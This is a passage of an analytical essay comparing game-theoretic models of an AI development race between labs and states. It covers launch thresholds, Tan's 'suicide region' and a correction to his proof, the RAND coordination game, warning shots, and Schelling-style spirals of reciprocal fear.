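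Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, study the same choice for scientists, who can let a private breakthrough mature or publish it before someone else does. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a model of this kind on projects in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures with objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started on it. The most promising projects were 60% more likely than the least promising to end in a race between teams. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

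Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were simply harder to work out by looking at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many structures and who cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker among those groups, which points to competition as the cause. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who read that a project was highly competitive also planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks. So a higher h does make people cut their checking short, roughly as the rule predicts. But the stakes were far lower than in a race to a decisive AI, and the mistakes were reversible. Other teams later redid much of the poor work, and Hill and Stein put the cost of improving it at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

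### A guess about someone who is also guessing

The rule treats h as known, but AI developers can see little of each other's most advanced work. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model of cooperation against catastrophe that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, because companies often have unreleased systems in the laboratory. A player therefore has to guess h from public products, leaks and hiring.

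People who fear being beaten may overestimate both the risk and the loss. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), 822 structural biologists estimated the chance that a competitor would beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average answer was 27%, compared with an actual rate of 3% in an archive of such projects. They also expected the beaten paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, while the measured gap was 21%. The question was hypothetical, but the biologists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with only the most similar projects in the archive.

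Both errors lead to launching too early. Suppose an AI developer made the first error and mistook a yearly chance of 3% for 27%. With an equally careful rival and D = 20, it would launch at a risk of 7.1% instead of 0.75%, about four and a half years too soon. No measurement shows that AI companies or governments misjudge their rivals this badly. But judging rivals is harder for them than for the biologists, whose field produces papers every week, so anyone can count how often a rival published first.

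A rival's silence is also ambiguous. If the player knows that the rival is racing, each quiet month brings the rival nearer to launching, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race. But each quiet month is also some evidence that the rival isn't racing, so h should fall if the player was unsure about that. An American official who is certain of a secret Chinese programme and one who doubts that it exists could draw opposite conclusions from the same year without a launch.

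Risk aversion is easier to add, because it has the same effect as a larger D. The rule works on averages, and a cautious player would count ruin as worse, relative to the prize, than the average suggests. This makes the player much more willing to wait if it trusts the rival's safety work, but only slightly more willing if it doesn't. Appeals to caution will therefore do little to persuade a government to wait if it has already decided its rival is reckless.

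The calculation's largest omission is that the rival also has a rule for deciding when to launch. In the calculation h is fixed, but in a real race it depends on what the rival expects this player to do. A developer that gets a system ready to launch at short notice, even purely as a precaution, gives its rival a reason to raise its estimate of how likely that developer is to launch.

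## Does a larger shared catastrophe make players hold back?

According to the launch rule, a player that trusts its rival's safety work should wait longer if a catastrophe would be worse. Tan, whose payoffs the rule borrows, models a race already under way and finds that the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on when players launch, so even the prospect of human extinction would not hold them back. The two results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if a player doesn't launch.

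### The suicide region

Tan asks when launching first is better than coming second. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is part of the payoff both to the leader, who launches first, and to the follower, so it drops out when he sets the two equal:

(1 − S)πV − I = SπV

Solving for V gives the preemption threshold, the smallest prize for which a player would rather launch than be beaten:

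V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The threshold doesn't contain D, and Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Holding back doesn't protect a player from its rival's accident, so the danger is no reason to let the rival go first.

His survival threshold is the smallest prize for which a launch is worth more than nothing to the player who makes it:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The social threshold belongs to an imaginary planner who adds up both players' payoffs and therefore counts the catastrophe twice:

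V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The table uses the numbers from the previous section, with I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| D = 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| D = 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |

With D = 20, a prize of 4 is above the preemption threshold but below the survival threshold, in the interval Tan calls the "suicide region". A player facing this prize would rather launch than be beaten, although it expects to lose 1.8 by launching.

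A player can also launch too early outside the region. If the prize were 8, the leader would expect to gain 1.4 and the follower to lose 4, so together they would be worse off. Tan infers that voluntary caution is not enough, because even a player that launches only when it expects to gain ignores the other's losses. His planner counts only the two players, and a planner who also counted everyone else would set an even higher threshold.

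Doubling D widens the suicide region from prizes between 1.25 and 6.25 to prizes between 1.25 and 11.25. Tan concludes that a greater danger enlarges the set of conditions under which players launch at a loss. That is correct, but the lower edge of the region doesn't move, so players launch for the same prizes as before, with worse results. As evidence for his conclusion, Tan points to 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while researchers were warning of extinction. The timing fits his model, but it would also fit governments that didn't believe the warnings.

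### A mistake in the proof

Tan's proof that the region exists contains an error. He requires the preemption threshold to be lower than the survival threshold, and rearranges that inequality into D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). But V appears in neither threshold, so it can't appear in the result. As long as S is below one half, multiplying out gives

I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − π)D)

and therefore

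D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the same condition for a scheme that builds on Tan's payoffs.

The correction helps Tan's argument. If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, and the region exists whenever a catastrophe would do any harm and safety is imperfect. If the loser's share is 0.2, the region exists once D exceeds about 1.7, whereas his own formula, at a prize of 4, would require 4.6. He also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when he measures the region's width. This flips a sign but doesn't affect his claim that the region widens with D.

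When the winner takes all, the formula he printed does give the size of catastrophe above which a player expects to lose by launching. In the example, that size is 11.

### If nobody launches

In the example, both players get 0 if nobody launches, which is better than the −1.8 from launching or the −4 from being beaten.

A player therefore has to ask how likely its rival is to launch if it holds back. Call that chance q, and suppose that the rival's system is equally safe. Holding back is worth −q(1 − π)D, so launching is better only if

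q > 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

| Loss from a catastrophe | Launch now | Rival launches | Nobody launches | Launch only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | always launch |
| D = 8 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0 | always launch |
| D = 20 | −1.8 | −4 | 0 | 45% |
| D = 40 | −5.8 | −8 | 0 | 73% |
| D = 100 | −17.8 | −20 | 0 | 89% |

In every row, launching is worth 2.2 more than being beaten, which is the cancellation effect. This difference settles the choice only if q is 1. When q is lower, launching exposes the player to the whole expected catastrophe and waiting to only part of it, so a larger D favours waiting. The yearly thresholds from the launch rule also rise with D.

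Below D = 11, a player does better by launching, whatever its rival does. Above 11, a player that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too, so both waiting becomes an equilibrium alongside both launching. The game is then a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argued on other grounds. A prize of 4 also enters the suicide region at D = 11, because that region consists of the prizes for which launching is worse than joint waiting but better than being beaten. For any prize in that region, two players who trusted each other would both hold back.

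Waiting together is also worth more than the 0 in the table, because safety research continues. With D = 20 and λ = 0.5, a launch breaks even after about eleven months, when the risk has fallen to 12.5%. After about 2.8 years the risk is 5% and a launch is worth 1.8, compared with −1.8 at the start. Tan places his model in the tradition of real options, the branch of finance that values the ability to wait. But his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, and he leaves valuing the option to wait to future research.

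Tan defends the assumption that the rival will launch by saying that a rival accelerates by default once a race is under way, and that a player that waits will see its rival either win or have an accident. This treats building as if it were launching. A rival that is building as fast as it can may still hold back the finished system. If it has the same payoffs, it too would lose 1.8 by launching and would do so only if it expected to be beaten. Tan accepts the point in one case. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to launch for a long time, the leader would "step off the ledge" and go back to weighing its own expected gains and losses.

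His prose makes a stronger case for launching than his formula does. He says the loser of the race loses its sovereignty, but with S = 0 the formula gives the loser the same payoff as if nobody had launched. Suppose instead that the loss from being beaten by a safe rival equals the value of the prize. Being beaten is then worth −7.2, and a player launches once q exceeds 25% instead of 45%. At D = 40, the threshold falls from 73% to 52%. Fear of subordination therefore makes players much more willing to launch, but a larger catastrophe still makes them less willing.

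Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence also depends on which alternative he compares a first move with. He takes the difference between the two cases to be that the threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with D. But that threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π, is his survival threshold with S = 0, and he gets it by comparing a strike with a peace in which nobody strikes. The same comparison for AI gives a threshold of 6.25, which also rises with D. A government certain of an enemy strike tomorrow would instead compare striking with being struck. With the payoffs of the AI model, D then cancels in the nuclear case too, and the threshold falls to 1.25.

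It is more reasonable to expect peace when there is a threat of retaliation. Without that threat, an AI developer has to rely on its rival's fear of causing an accident, and a rival that thinks its system is safe has no such fear.

### An advantage worth less than the danger

Abraham and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, describe a game that includes both comparisons. Two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop general AI, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers, even if the cautious country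 gets there first.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at baseline** | 50, 50 | 20 − c, 80 − c |
| **Country accelerates** | 80 − c, 20 − c | 50 − c, 50 − c |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating adds 30 to a country's expected prize but lowers its payoff by c. If c is 20, both countries accelerate and end up with 30 each instead of 50, a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, a country prefers caution when its rival is cautious, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. The game changes at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B). That is always less than half of the first-mover advantage, A − B, whereas Tan's summary of the result suggests that the danger must exceed the whole advantage.

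If the rival accelerates, c appears in the country's payoff whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating is better by 30 however large c is. This is Tan's cancellation effect, but it applies only in this column of the table. Both models therefore imply that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large the shared danger is. In the RAND model, though, a large enough danger adds a second equilibrium in which both countries are cautious, which Tan's comparison omits.

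Tan objected that the RAND model has countries choose their pace before any race has begun. A repeated version of the model partly answers this. In each round, general AI arrives with some probability, and the countries can change pace between rounds. Suppose both promise to stay at baseline until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. A country that breaks the promise gains an advantage for only one round, then faces an accelerating rival. With a one-in-ten chance of arrival per round and the numbers above, breaking the promise benefits a country only if c is below 3, compared with 30 in the single-round game. With an even chance of arrival, the threshold is 15.

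The threat of a lasting race can thus make a modest shared danger enough to restrain both countries while general AI is far off, but the threat weakens as arrival gets closer. Tan's model describes the last round, after which neither country can punish the other. The threat also works only if each country can see within a round that the other has sped up, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification. Profits from ordinary AI products also matter. If two racing countries each earned one unit more per round than two cautious ones, and arrival had a one-in-ten chance, c would have to exceed 12 instead of 3.

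In the RAND model, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that joins a race therefore adds nothing to the risk its rival has already created, so the danger cancels in the right-hand column. If two hasty countries were more dangerous than one, the danger would not fully cancel. The researchers list the fixed c among the model's limitations.

### Four strategic worlds

The model by Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes that extra danger. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and only the winner's safety level determines whether a catastrophe follows. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win with a safe system. If it races too, it gives up that chance, so it adds danger even when the rival is already racing.

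A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. Racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing brings none. Racing also raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, which the paper calls technological uncertainty. In the main case, with equally capable states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time.

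The paper's formulas give two limits for C. Above about 1.6, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Only above about 8.9 does it prefer to pause even if its rival races. The limits divide the possibilities into what the paper calls worlds:

- **Preemption**, below 1.6, where racing together is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust**, between the limits, where racing together and pausing together are both stable.
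- **Safe Harmony**, above 8.9, where both states pause whatever the other does.
- **Subversion**, which requires one state to be ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. For example, if the leader would win 88% of contests at equal pace and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because it has a chance to overtake.

The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the limits for equally capable states. The last two rows apply the paper's formulas to risk levels it doesn't report.

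| Assumption | Pausing together is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing brings a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing brings a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21 |

When racing is riskier, it is easier for both states to hold back but harder for one to hold back while the other races. This is because the model ties speed to recklessness, so a state that takes a 30% risk is also much faster than one that pauses. A state that pauses against such a rival will almost certainly lose, and it gains little safety because the reckless state will probably be the one to launch. More dangerous racing therefore enlarges the Trust world at both ends.

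The surveys behind the 15% figure support it only loosely. The typical forecast of human extinction was around 5%, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of that magnitude, and an earlier panel put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Respondents were judging advanced AI in general, whereas the model needs the difference in risk between a state that races and one that pauses. The model also assumes that a pause removes the risk completely. The paper presents σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, and σ instead changes how much a reckless sprint improves the odds.

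The model is still useful for comparing the earlier examples. In the first section's example, the prize and the catastrophe were both 100, so C is 1 and the players are in the Preemption world. In Tan's example, the catastrophe is five times the prize, so C is 5. At Tan's risk of 20%, the limits are about 1.2 and 11.8, which puts the players in the Trust world. Tan expects these players to launch at a loss, but in the other two models they could pause together if each could count on the other.

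### How much danger one player adds

These models differ more in how much of the danger one player's haste creates than in how bad a catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, haste creates none of the danger, because an equally dangerous launch would happen anyway. In the RAND model, haste creates all of the danger if the rival is cautious and none if the rival isn't.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) takes a position in between. In its model, labs choose how fast to build, not when to launch. Each of three labs runs its own research and accounts for a third of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all. A lab that speeds up is exposed to the danger it adds, but it gives that danger only a third of the weight that a common rule for the whole industry would. Speeding up also improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.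 The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because some lab will win the prize in any case.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the delay must cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for the month's lost value. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. Ignoring the other labs' share of the hazard accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

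He applies this to the period between an AI that automates machine-learning coding and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Incentives | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab weighs all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
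| Labs weigh a third of it, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Sharing a catastrophe does slow these labs. Without a prize to compete for, they would take three times as long, even though each ignores two-thirds of the harm it does. Competition for the prize outweighs that restraint, partly because the harm is shared. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

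Gan's figures describe a scenario, and he took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, which is partly why the contest plays such a large role. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, and averaging over the order in which he removes the two forces, the contest explains 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. The firmer finding is that impatience and ignoring others' losses can't produce such a fast race by themselves.

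In Gan's model, a lab loses only its business in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh, who make a similar assumption, observe that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. A company head who also expects to die in the catastrophe has more reason to slow down than Gan's labs do.

### Would a warning shot slow the race?

Many people expect a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to come before a total one, and hope that it will frighten everyone into caution. Tan gives three examples: a trading program that sets off a global financial collapse, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals to balance its load, and a pathogen made with the help of openly available models. He predicts that such events would not slow the race, because they would raise the players' estimate of D, which cancels out. If each player thought its own system was safer, a warning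 shot would even speed up the race, through the saviour premium. He makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to legal liability or an agreement to share the prize.

The prediction assumes that a warning shot changes only D. But an accident also shows how often these systems escape control, which is evidence about π, and players can draw different lessons from it. The table uses the earlier choice between launching now and holding back, with V = 4 and I = 1.

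| What the player concludes from the accident | Launch only if the rival's chance of launching exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (D = 20, both systems 80% safe) | 45% |
| A catastrophe would be twice as bad | 73% |
| Both systems are only 50% safe | 90% |
| The rival's system is only 60% safe, its own still 80% | 23% |
| Its own system is only 50% safe, the rival's still 80% | never launches |

In the last row, the player's own launch is worth −9 and a rival's launch is worth −4, so the player would rather the rival launched first. In the row above it, the same kind of accident halves the level of suspicion at which the player launches. The effect depends on whether people blame the accident on the technology or on the company that had it. A developer that dismisses an accident as a competitor's carelessness will become more willing to launch, while the competitor will become less willing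 if it learns from the accident.

Even if everyone draws the cautious lesson, restraint may not follow. In the RAND model, a larger c can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but if two countries are already racing, neither has a reason to stop unless the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a model of two firms that adjust their speed over time. Racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, lasting joint restraint is when the risk is high, and both are possible when it is intermediate. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where two players have fixed strategies, both cutting corners is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of ruin is below about 52%, and both being careful is the only one above about 92%. Either outcome is possible in between, so a warning shot that raised the players'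 estimate of that risk from 40% to 70% would make restraint possible but would not be enough to bring it about.

Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires the United States and China to share an assessment that the danger outweighs the first-mover advantage. A public accident is one way they could reach that assessment because, unlike private fear, it is visible to everyone at the same time. Abraham and colleagues also mention that small accidents could provoke a public backlash that stalls the hasty developer. That developer would then gain less from haste, which weakens the incentive to race even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

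Roussel and colleagues believe that fear is already growing. They cite a March 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. They also point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

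The larger difficulty is that C measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and expectations of that value have risen too. Abraham and colleagues quote estimates that AI could add as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy. If a government comes to see a catastrophe as twice as bad and a safe win as twice as valuable, C stays the same, so in the model the government has no more reason to pause.

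## Can two players who both want to wait still end up launching?

In the running example, with a loss of 20 from a catastrophe and two systems that are each 80% safe, a player expects −1.8 if it launches, −4 if its rival launches first, and 0 if nobody does. Both players prefer that nobody launches. Each may still launch because it fears the other will, and the other's only reason to launch may be the same fear.

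The classic account of this problem is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) by the economist Thomas Schelling, who was writing about nuclear war. Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear the other's fear, even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament. In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the man would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

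A player can never be certain that a rival will wait, even if the rival fully intends to. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes government decisions as an imperfect process. The outcome of a crisis can depend on who happens to be present, and a government may take an irrevocable step on a false alarm. He adds that there may be a level below which nobody can reduce this danger without creating worse ones. An AI developer that intends to wait might likewise launch because someone misread a report.

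### How much fear is enough

In the previous section's example, a player launches once it thinks its rival is more than 45% likely to launch. This threshold is 1.8/(1.8 + 2.2), where 1.8 is the loss from launching needlessly and 2.2 is the gain from not being beaten.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, distinguish predatory from preemptive incentives. A predatory player attacks a peaceful rival for gain, while a preemptive player attacks because it expects to be attacked. Neither player in the example has a predatory incentive, since launching against a rival that waits loses 1.8, but the preemptive incentive alone can be enough to make them launch.

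The table gives the break-even belief for a player whose own system is 80% safe.

| Rival's chance of safety | D = 20 | D = 40 | D without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (equally safe) | 45% | 72.5% | approaches 100% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 48% | approaches 67% |
| 0.6 | 22.5% | 36% | approaches 50% |

With an equally safe rival, a larger catastrophe makes a needless launch worse but doesn't change the benefit of preempting the rival's launch. With a careless rival, that benefit grows too, so the break-even belief rises much less. If the rival is only 60% safe, the break-even belief stays under 50% for any D. A player that cared only about the catastrophe would compare its own 20% risk with the rival's 40% risk, and would launch once the rival was more than 50% likely to go first.

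Chassang and Padró i Miquel found a similar tension with weapons. When both sides have the same information, weapons always help keep the peace. When their information differs, larger stocks of weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain, because a well-armed rival is a less attractive target but does more harm if it attacks first. The paper also shows that unequal military strength can help peace in this case.

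According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), hostility on one side of a military conflict encourages hostility on the other only if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. An AI catastrophe would do great harm, but backing down would not protect a player from it. Fear of a rival therefore still encourages a launch, unless the player thinks its own system is much less safe than its rival's.

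### How small doubts multiply

A small doubt doesn't make either player launch if each knows that the other's break-even belief is 45%. Suppose each sees a 10% chance that the other will launch by mistake. Since 10% is below 45%, both can wait. Each can also work out that the other has no reason to launch, so the estimate stays at 10%. Schelling's multiplier requires something more, such as uncertainty about what the other player wants.

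Suppose a rival can be one of three types. A reckless player always launches. A suspicious player thinks the other's system is only 60% safe, so it breaks even at 22.5%. A trusting player thinks both systems are equally safe and breaks even at 45%. Neither side knows which type it faces, but both know how likely each type is.

| Reckless | Suspicious | Trusting | Lowest stable chance that the rival launches |
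|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

In the top row, a 20% chance that the rival is reckless is too small to make a suspicious player launch, so only reckless players need to launch. In the bottom row, the chance is 25%, which is enough to make suspicious players launch too. That raises the chance of a launch by the rival to 50%, which is enough to make trusting players launch as well. An increase of five percentage points in the chance of a reckless rival therefore makes everyone launch, including the half of players who trusted the rival's safety work and wanted to wait.

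Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved a general result of this kind in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Being unarmed against an armed rival is worse than paying any of these costs. Nearly all states would prefer that neither side armed, but a few have such low costs that they always arm.

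If the gain from arming alone is tiny, a state arms when it thinks the rival's chance of arming exceeds the cost of arming divided by the loss from being caught unarmed. With a cost of 1.8 and a loss of 4, that threshold is 45%, as in the launch example.

Their "multiplier condition" holds if at least 10% of states have a break-even belief of 10% or below, at least 20% have one of 20% or below, and so on up to the highest break-even belief. The only equilibrium is then for both states to arm, whatever their costs and no matter how few states are of the type that always arms.

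Suppose that 1% of players always launch and that the break-even beliefs of the other 99% are spread evenly between 0 and 50%. The 1% chance that the other player will launch persuades the most nervous players to launch too, which raises the share that launches to 3%. That persuades slightly calmer players, and the share climbs to 7%, 15%, 30%, 60% and finally 100%. Every player in this spiral reasons correctly, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis had attributed arms spirals to irrationality.

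The spiral stops if players' break-even beliefs are high enough and close together. If 1% of players are reckless and the rest break even between 40% and 50%, a 1% chance of facing a reckless rival isn't enough to make the others launch. The size of the reckless minority can matter less than how much everyone else's break-even beliefs vary. In the launch example, a player's break-even belief could be 22.5% or 72.5%, depending on its private views about the rival's safety work and the size of a catastrophe. AI developers and governments may differ that much, though nobody has measured it.

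The spiral also requires each side to be unsure of the other's motives. If everyone knows one state's cost of arming, and states that always arm are rare enough, there is almost always an equilibrium in which both hold back. A player that could make its motives plain might therefore prevent the spiral even if its rival's stayed hidden.

### What talking can do

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two states exchange messages before deciding. The messages aren't binding, and every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if aggressive states made threats and peaceful ones offered reassurance, the result would always be an arms race. A threat would prompt the rival to arm, so the aggressive states would offer reassurance too.

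They found a less obvious arrangement that works. States with moderate costs of arming sound hawkish, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive states both sound conciliatory. If both states sound hawkish, neither arms, because their messages show that neither is one of the aggressive states that always arm. If one sounds hawkish and the other conciliatory, both arm. If both sound conciliatory, they usually refrain, although an aggressive state will still arm against a peaceful one.

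Middling states accept the risk of sounding hawkish because they most want to know what the rival will do. Once they have identified themselves, nearly all the states that still sound dovish are peaceful, and too few nervous states remain among them to sustain a spiral of fear. If always-arming states are rare enough, talking can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

A conciliatory statement is therefore weak evidence about the state that makes it, because the most dangerous states make the same statement. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a fleet 35% the size of Britain's without intending to respect the limit. They also warn that talking can't help if the advantage of moving first is so large that players want to attack even a peaceful rival. In the launch example, this happens when D is below 11.

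### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma and think that states prefer mutual restraint strongly enough to make cooperation practical. Under their payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will wait with probability c expects 10c from waiting and 1 + c from racing, so it does better to wait whenever c is above one ninth. A state would therefore race only if it were at least 89% sure that its rival would race, so they think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect.

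Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples implies a much lower figure. In it, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. They accept that the United States would go ahead. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would do so whenever it put China's chance above 10%.

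The gap between 89% and 10% comes mostly from how much harm a player expects from racing while the rival waits. In their table of payoffs, that harm is large because it includes the danger of war and of an extreme concentration of power at home. The example includes only a 10% risk of losing control. By the time a developer has a finished system, the period in which a rival might attack the project is nearly over, and safety research may have reduced the risk of losing control. Their trust dilemma therefore fits the decision to start a race better than the decision to launch at the end of one.

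The 2026 post that quoted Hunter Ash to disagree with him calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side builds a superintelligence, it either wins the prize or brings catastrophe on both. Building against an idle rival is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, restraint can be stable only when the risk exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

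The formula doesn't include the loss from being beaten, because it compares building with a situation in which neither side builds. Ash's fear that the other side will win therefore can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it makes the trust dilemma harder to escape, since a player who dreads losing will launch on less suspicion. The post's author accepts that the hard part is assuring each side that the other will comply.

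Winning may also be worth more to the people who decide than to their countries. One reader of the post noted that a leader might expect a superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, doubling W raises the threshold risk from 10% to 18%.

### Why others expect the rival to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known advocates of an American race to superintelligence. As Katzke and Futerman quote him, superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and those who have it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't." Advocates of racing argue that every major power will come to see that falling behind would be intolerable, and that no treaty could offer enough assurance. They therefore consider a race inevitable and attempts at cooperation possibly naive.

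These arguments apply in a trust dilemma as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides would be better off waiting, and each would wait if it trusted the other. Someone who accepts this can still want to race because they think there is a 60% chance that China will race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the rival will behave. The distinction between the games still matters because evidence of Chinese restraint would sway a player in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

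Katzke and Futerman reply that the argument for racing assumes states are rational and well informed. They argue that a Chinese government that understood what superintelligence could do would also understand the dangers of racing, and would prefer mutual restraint. If it didn't understand, it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no rival to race against.

This leaves out a rival that understands the advantage but not the danger. A government could be convinced that superintelligence would give it military dominance and that its engineers could control it. With the numbers in the launch example, a player that thinks its system is more than 87.5% likely to be safe expects to gain by launching even if nobody else is close. Such a rival would be reckless in the sense used above, but not irrational given its beliefs. An American government can't easily rule out facing one.

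Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. Baliga and Sjöström's result counts against this, because the states in their model are fully rational and still arm with certainty. The states would also need to know enough about each other's fears, which can be hard. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* explains that a player with no hostile intentions may be unable to rule out that its opponent is extremely hostile, or that its opponent believes the player is.

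### Stopping when the rival can see it

So far, each player has made a single decision, but in a real race, players can watch each other and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. This risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built.

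The model therefore describes a pause in building rather than a decision to launch. The firm that stops later earns higher profits for good, but its rival keeps earning too, so stopping first costs much less than it would in a race to a decisive AI. The firms still face the same problem of trust. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if it expected the other to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh bound how far the technology goes when each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped. It always reaches at least the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. It never goes beyond the level at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop. A firm with that belief overestimates what it can gain by continuing, because its rival is still advancing. At the upper limit, even this overestimated gain no longer justifies the risk.

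Stopping at the upper limit is safe, so neither firm crosses it. Each firm can work out in advance that if it stops, the other will see this, have nothing more to gain by going on, and stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each can rely on the remaining ones to stop in turn.

The limits can still be very dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas to values from its charts, where the disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit.

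| Where the firms stop | Disaster rate at that point | Chance that a disaster has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point for the two firms | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 0.80 | 78% |

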